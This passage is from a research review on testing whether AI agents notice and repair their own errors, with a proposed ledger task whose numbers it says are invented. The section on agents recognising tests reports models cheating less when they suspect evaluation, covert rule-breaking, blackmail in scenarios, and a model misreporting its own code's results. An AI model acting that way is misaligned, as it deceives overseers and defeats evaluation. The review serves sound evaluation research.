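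In the version with trained reflection, a reflection earns the task reward if it correctly predicts whether the attempt succeeded, and zero otherwise. This reward does not score the lesson itself. In the paper's analysis, a failed attempt earns no task reward, so correctly recognising a failure would earn nothing, and a model could collect the full reward by always predicting success. Rewarding correct predictions equally after successes and failures would remove this incentive.

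The method still worked well. Compared with the same Qwen2.5-7B model after standard reinforcement learning, success rose from 77.3% to 95.6% on ALFWorld, from 66.9% to 82.3% on WebShop and from 11.2% to 38.3% on Sokoban, a puzzle in which one bad push can make the level unsolvable. On WebShop, where Reflexion had made no progress, two further comparisons indicate how much the lessons contributed:

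| WebShop, first attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 66.9% |
| The same, with an improved way of crediting rewards | 74.7% |
| RetroAgent, no lessons at test time | 77.1% |
| RetroAgent, with lessons | 82.3% |

A change to the reward calculation that involves no reflection produces about half of RetroAgent's gain over the standard method. Removing the lessons at test time lowered RetroAgent's score by 5.2 points. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model had largely absorbed the lessons into its weights during training. That is possible, but the result also means that most of the agent's success doesn't depend on reading what it wrote about its failures.

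Better self-assessment didn't always mean better performance. When the model could compare each attempt with an earlier one that had the opposite outcome, its predictions became more accurate, but its success rate on WebShop was only 77.1%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned to spot differences between the two attempts but not to judge one alone. Removing the reward for predictions lowered success from 82.3% to 75.8%, so that reward seems to have helped despite its flaw.

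RetroAgent also adapted to some new conditions. In unseen ALFWorld rooms, it succeeded on 92.9% of tasks at the first attempt and 100% within three attempts. It beat the comparison methods on Minesweeper boards with more mines than it had trained on. Both tests used harder or rearranged versions of familiar tasks, which is less of a change than the new types of task in In-context Training.

RetroAgent's improvement over repeated attempts is weak evidence that it learns from failure. Its success rate on WebShop rose from 82.3% on the first attempt to 99.0% within three, but three independent attempts, each with an 82.3% chance of success, would be expected to succeed at least once 99.4% of the time. The model with standard training and no lessons rose from 66.9% to 97.1%. RetroAgent is structured as meta-reflection because it applies its lessons to later tasks as well as to retries, but most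 of its measured gains could come from ordinary training.

### Lessons about how to check

The lessons so far mostly concern the task, such as where the lamp is or which exit to avoid. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Meta-Reasoning*, also store lessons about checking. In their system, the same model plays three roles on maths problems. A Reasoner solves the problem, a Monitor looks for errors, and a Controller accepts the answer, patches it or orders a restart. After each batch of problems, the system writes separate lessons for each role, so the Monitor can learn how to look for errors and the Controller can learn when to restart. Of the methods here, this one's design is closest to meta-reflection.

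With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on 500 competition problems was 72.7% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 79.2% with the three roles and no lessons, and 85.1% with lessons. The Reasoner alone, with lessons, reached 80.5%. No version kept only the Monitor's and Controller's lessons, so it is unclear how much the lessons about checking added. The system learns without seeing correct answers. It counts a problem as a success if the Controller accepted the first answer, so a wrong answer that the Controller accepted can become an example for later problems.

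Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons are mostly specific to one kind of task. In their main example, the model has to add three distant terms of a number sequence, and the lesson it retrieves describes the same kind of sequence and the same sum. Such a lesson could raise accuracy without improving how well the model checks its work. A stricter test would store only the Monitor's lessons from one kind of problem and measure whether the Monitor finds more planted errors in another.

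## Building a task from these parts

A new task can combine a silent fault in a place known to the experimenter with scores that depend only on what the agent does. The example below, including its numbers, is made up. An agent has 40 actions to reconcile a company's ledger with its bank statement, and in half of the episodes the ledger software changes an entry the agent has already made. The task measures whether the agent notices the change, finds it and repairs it, and whether anything it wrote about the problem affected what it did.

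### One episode

The bank statement lists 30 payments. The agent posts one payment with each of its first 20 actions, copying the amount into the ledger and choosing the invoice it belongs to. After each action, the software returns the new balance. The agent can't reopen earlier entries yet.

In an episode with a fault, the software swaps two digits of an earlier entry between the 12th and 18th actions, for example changing $418 to $481. The agent gets no message about this, but the ledger now shows an extra $63 of spending. If the balance was $12,350 and the agent posts a $100 payment, the new balance should be $12,250, but the agent sees $12,187. Every later balance follows correctly from that figure, so the only visible evidence is one line that doesn't add up.

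That line also helps locate the fault. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9, and a difference of 63 means the last two digits differ by 7, as 1 and 8 do. Three entries in each ledger fit this pattern, so arithmetic alone cannot identify the faulty one.

After its 20th action, the agent writes a note of up to 150 words containing whatever it needs to finish the month. The software then deletes the agent's earlier reasoning but keeps the note and the record of payments and balances. In the remaining 20 actions, the agent has to post ten more payments and close the month, which leaves nine spare actions. It can use these to amend earlier entries or to open them and see the ledger's amount beside the bank's.

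The agent loses 1 point each time it opens an entry and 20 points for each entry that is wrong at the close. Without the 1-point deduction, a sensible agent would look every time, and its checks would not show what it had noticed. Opening an entry at random has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the fault in an episode that has one. Only half of the episodes have a fault, so a random look saves half a point on average, less than the point deducted. Looking therefore improves the expected score only if the agent has some evidence that something is wrong. In the main condition, the prompt lists these deductions among the other rules and contains no mention of reflection or instruction to check the work.

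### Scores from the log

A program computes four scores from the logged state of the ledger and the agent's actions. The last two columns show invented results for 200 episodes of each kind.

| Score | What counts | With a fault | Without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | After its 20th action, the agent opens or amends an earlier entry | 140 (70%) | 40 (20%), all false alarms |
| Location | The altered entry is one of the first two it opens or amends | 128 (64%) | – |
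| Repair | The altered entry has the right amount at the close | 120 (60%) | – |
| Final success | All 30 entries are right and there are no others | 104 (52%) | 174 (87%) |

In 60 of the 80 episodes without a repair, the agent never rechecked its earlier work, so its main weakness is detecting errors. An outcome-based benchmark would report only the last row. If it checked only the closing balance, it would also pass an agent that posted a $63 "correction" and left the wrong entry in place.

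A measure called d′ combines the detection rate, or hit rate, with the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For 70% and 20%, the values are 0.524 and −0.842, so d′ is about 1.37. An agent that looks back equally often with and without a fault has a d′ of 0. With 200 episodes of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the d′ of 1.37 runs from about 1.10 to 1.64. With 30 of each, it would run from 0.67 to 2.06, which is too wide to rank most agents.

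The measure comes from signal detection theory. Liu and colleagues explain that psychologists use this theory to separate sensitivity from bias, such as a general tendency to be confident. The separation matters when an experimenter changes the prompt. Suppose a request to check raises the hit rate to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 47%. The agent now catches many more faults, but its d′ is still about 1.36, so the request has made it more willing to check but no better at telling when something is wrong.

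### The comparison conditions

The run can split into several copies after the 20th action. Each copy inherits the same ledger, and only the condition differs.

| Condition | What changes | Explanation it helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | The software alters nothing | The agent looks back out of habit |
| A colleague's work | The prompt attributes the first 20 entries and the note to a colleague | The agent can't find this fault in anyone's work |
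| Request to check | The prompt asks the agent to check earlier entries before closing | The agent can't make the repair even when it tries |
| Fresh attempt | The agent loses its note and gets as many tokens to think afresh as the note took | A second look or extra computation produced the repair |
| Exchanged note | The agent gets a note from another episode | Any note would have had the same effect |

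The colleague condition avoids a problem in Self-Correction Bench, where the model continued its own reply in one condition and started a new one in the other. Here the agent starts from the same point and reads the same record in both conditions, so only the attribution differs. The fresh attempt is the resampling baseline. The request to check separates ability from initiative, as ReTrace did by telling agents to go back.

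Even with these conditions, a repair shows only that the agent monitors the state of its work. It doesn't show that the agent can find flaws in its own reasoning, because the software made the error. The agent will also make mistakes of its own, such as choosing the wrong invoice. Scoring repairs of those separately would show whether success with planted faults carries over to them.

### How many episodes the task needs

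Suppose that agents repair 60% of faults with their own note and 45% with an exchanged one. An experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false positive if there is none, needs this many episodes in each condition:

n = (1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.60, p₂ = 0.45 and their average p̄ = 0.525, this is (1.384 + 0.588)² / 0.0225, or about 173. All 173 must contain a fault, because without one there is nothing to repair. Detecting a difference between 60% and 55% would take about 1,530, so 173 is too few to detect the differences of a few points that many self-correction studies report.

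The formula assumes independent episodes. Splitting each run into copies pairs the results, which can reduce the number needed. If 25% of the ledgers end in a repair only with the agent's own note and 10% only with the exchanged one, about 120 pairs are enough. Reusing ledgers increases the number needed. With five runs per ledger and a correlation of 0.2 between runs of the same ledger, it rises from 173 episodes to about 311.

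### Exchanging the notes

Suppose entry 11 is wrong, and the agent's own note says it looks wrong. The experimenter replaces that note with one the same model wrote at the same point in another episode, where entry 7 was at fault. An agent that uses the note will open entry 7 first, while one that works from the balances will still open entry 11. If the swap doesn't change the agent's later actions, the agent wasn't using the note, even if the note sounded perceptive.

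Actions also vary by chance from one run to the next, so the experimenter needs several runs with each note. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about reasoning in general. A single continuation can't show what an edit caused, so the paper's method is to regenerate the text after the edit many times. In scenarios where models resort to blackmail, this method showed that sentences about self-preservation had little causal effect on the outcome, even though they seem to supply the motive.

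Other experiments found large effects. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) exchanged reasoning between versions of a model saved at different stages of training. On ten problems, the receiving models could answer correctly without any reasoning but were given reasoning that led to a wrong answer. They gave that wrong answer on all ten. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three open-weight models and compared 30,000 altered responses with 15,000 ordinary ones. The hints influenced the responses, but the models did not acknowledge this. Exchanging an agent's note is therefore a better test of whether the agent relied on it than asking the agent.

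These mixed results suggest that written reasoning sometimes drives behaviour and sometimes doesn't, so each task needs its own test. Several details affect what an exchange can show:

- **Timing.** *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) swapped internal states between pairs of problems in models that reason without words. A swap at the start of the reasoning produced the other problem's answer in 90.1% of cases, but by the fifth step only 0.5%. The ledger agent must therefore receive the exchanged note before it decides what to open.
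- **Redundancy.** In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), changing a single reasoning step rarely mattered, because the model could recover the answer from other steps. The ledger agent can likewise recover its suspicion from the balances. If nothing changes after the exchange, the agent didn't need the note in this task, but it might rely on one when the record is missing.
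- **Copying.** An agent might open entry 7 merely because the number appears in the note. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) addresses a similar worry about a navigating agent by changing only words such as "left" and "right" in its reasoning, leaving the description of the scene intact. Changing only the entry number in the ledger agent's own note would show whether it follows the number or the explanation around it.

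An exchange both removes the agent's own note and adds a misleading one. The fresh attempt, made without a note, separates these two effects. Suppose again that the repair rate is 60% with the agent's own note and 45% with an exchanged one. If the rate without a note is 59%, the agent's own notes barely help and the exchanged ones do harm. If it is 46%, the agent's own notes help.

Agents may readily accept a swapped note as their own. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) followed a coding agent whose software repeatedly condensed its history into a summary. The agent treated judgements in the summary as things it had established itself. It almost always showed that it knew its memory had been condensed, but this awareness alone did not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones.

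### Agents that recognise the test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may check its work more carefully than it would in real use. In one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure from Anthropic that comes closer to measuring whether the model acts on this suspicion. In 43% of audit transcripts, a model judge concluded from internal readings that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. As cheema points out, Anthropic did not report the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

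Experiments that change models' awareness of being tested give some idea of its effect. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights, September '25* describes a study that edited the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick, tentative experiment in which models were told that their environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

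The content of the warning seems to matter. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling agents only that they were under evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the test's objective correctly and naming it incorrectly shifted their success rates substantially in opposite directions. The sentence in peralice's experiment mentions agent behaviour, so it may have worked partly as a hint about the objective. This is a good reason to keep the word "reflection" out of the ledger task's main prompt, since it would reveal what the experimenter wants to see.

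Recognizing a test could also make an agent less careful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was attacking were simulated. A ledger agent might similarly dismiss the missing $63 as an artifact of the test.

If suspicion of a test makes an agent look back more often in every episode, hits and false alarms both rise, and the experimenter can detect much of the effect with d′. But the fault may cause the suspicion, because software that silently changes numbers looks like a trap. The experimenter should therefore count the remarks about testing that the agent makes before the 12th action, when episodes with and without a fault are still identical. Removing such remarks from the notes in some runs, as the 2025 study did with reasoning, would show whether they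 affect the repair rate.

### Unreliable judges

All four scores can be computed without a model judge, but an experimenter may want one to decide whether each note describes the fault correctly. The judge's errors can make two conditions look different when they are not. Suppose half the notes in each condition are correct, and the judge never approves a wrong one. If it rejects 10% of the correct notes in one condition and 30% in the other, perhaps because the notes in the second are terser, it will report that 45% and 35% of the notes are correct.

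AISI revised its model judge for detecting cheating several times to reduce false positives, then tested it on cases that people had identified by hand. It still treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because the judge may miss some attempts. People who review a judge's verdicts can also make mistakes. When peralice skimmed the runs that a grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code. A person checking the ledger judge should therefore compare each note with the log, without knowing which condition the note came from.

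### Training on the task

Once the task is public, developers may train models on it, deliberately or by accident. A trained model could learn that the task's ledgers often contain swapped digits, and look for them without having noticed anything wrong. Its score would rise without any general improvement in self-evaluation.

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) applied this kind of training to ten small open-weight models. The models were trained to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories left out of training. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was only 0.04. After training, a predictor that used the models' activations reached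 0.73. Because the two figures use different measures of confidence, training may not account for the whole increase.

A correlation of 0.73 might suggest that the models had learned to recognise their errors. Yax and colleagues compared the predictions with a second quantity, the consistency of a model's answers:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts all of it on one option, right or wrong. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the 97% option is correct and 0.01 if it is not.

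On the science and medical questions, the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They were therefore far too high for many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test categories closely resembled the training ones, the same model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions went back to following consistency. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more the predictions followed consistency.

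Yax and colleagues interpret consistency as first-person knowledge, because the model reads a property of its own state. They interpret accuracy on familiar questions as third-person knowledge, because the model has learned its record on similar questions, which an outside observer could also learn. The results may not carry over to agents, because the experiments used only multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, and the training left the models unable to answer questions.

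If they do, they point to a particular weakness in the ledger task. An agent that posted $418 will give that amount each time it recalls the entry, so checking its answers for consistency won't reveal that the ledger now shows $481. The agent can detect the change only by comparing the balances or opening the entry.

An experimenter can detect the effect of training on the published task by testing an agent on three versions, each less like the original than the last. The first uses new ledgers with swapped digits, the second uses ledgers with a different fault, such as a duplicated payment, and the third uses stockroom records in which a count changes silently. An agent that has learned only the published task should do well on the first version and lose most of its d′ on the third. To check whether the third is simply harder, the experimenter can give all three to a model trained before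 the task was published.
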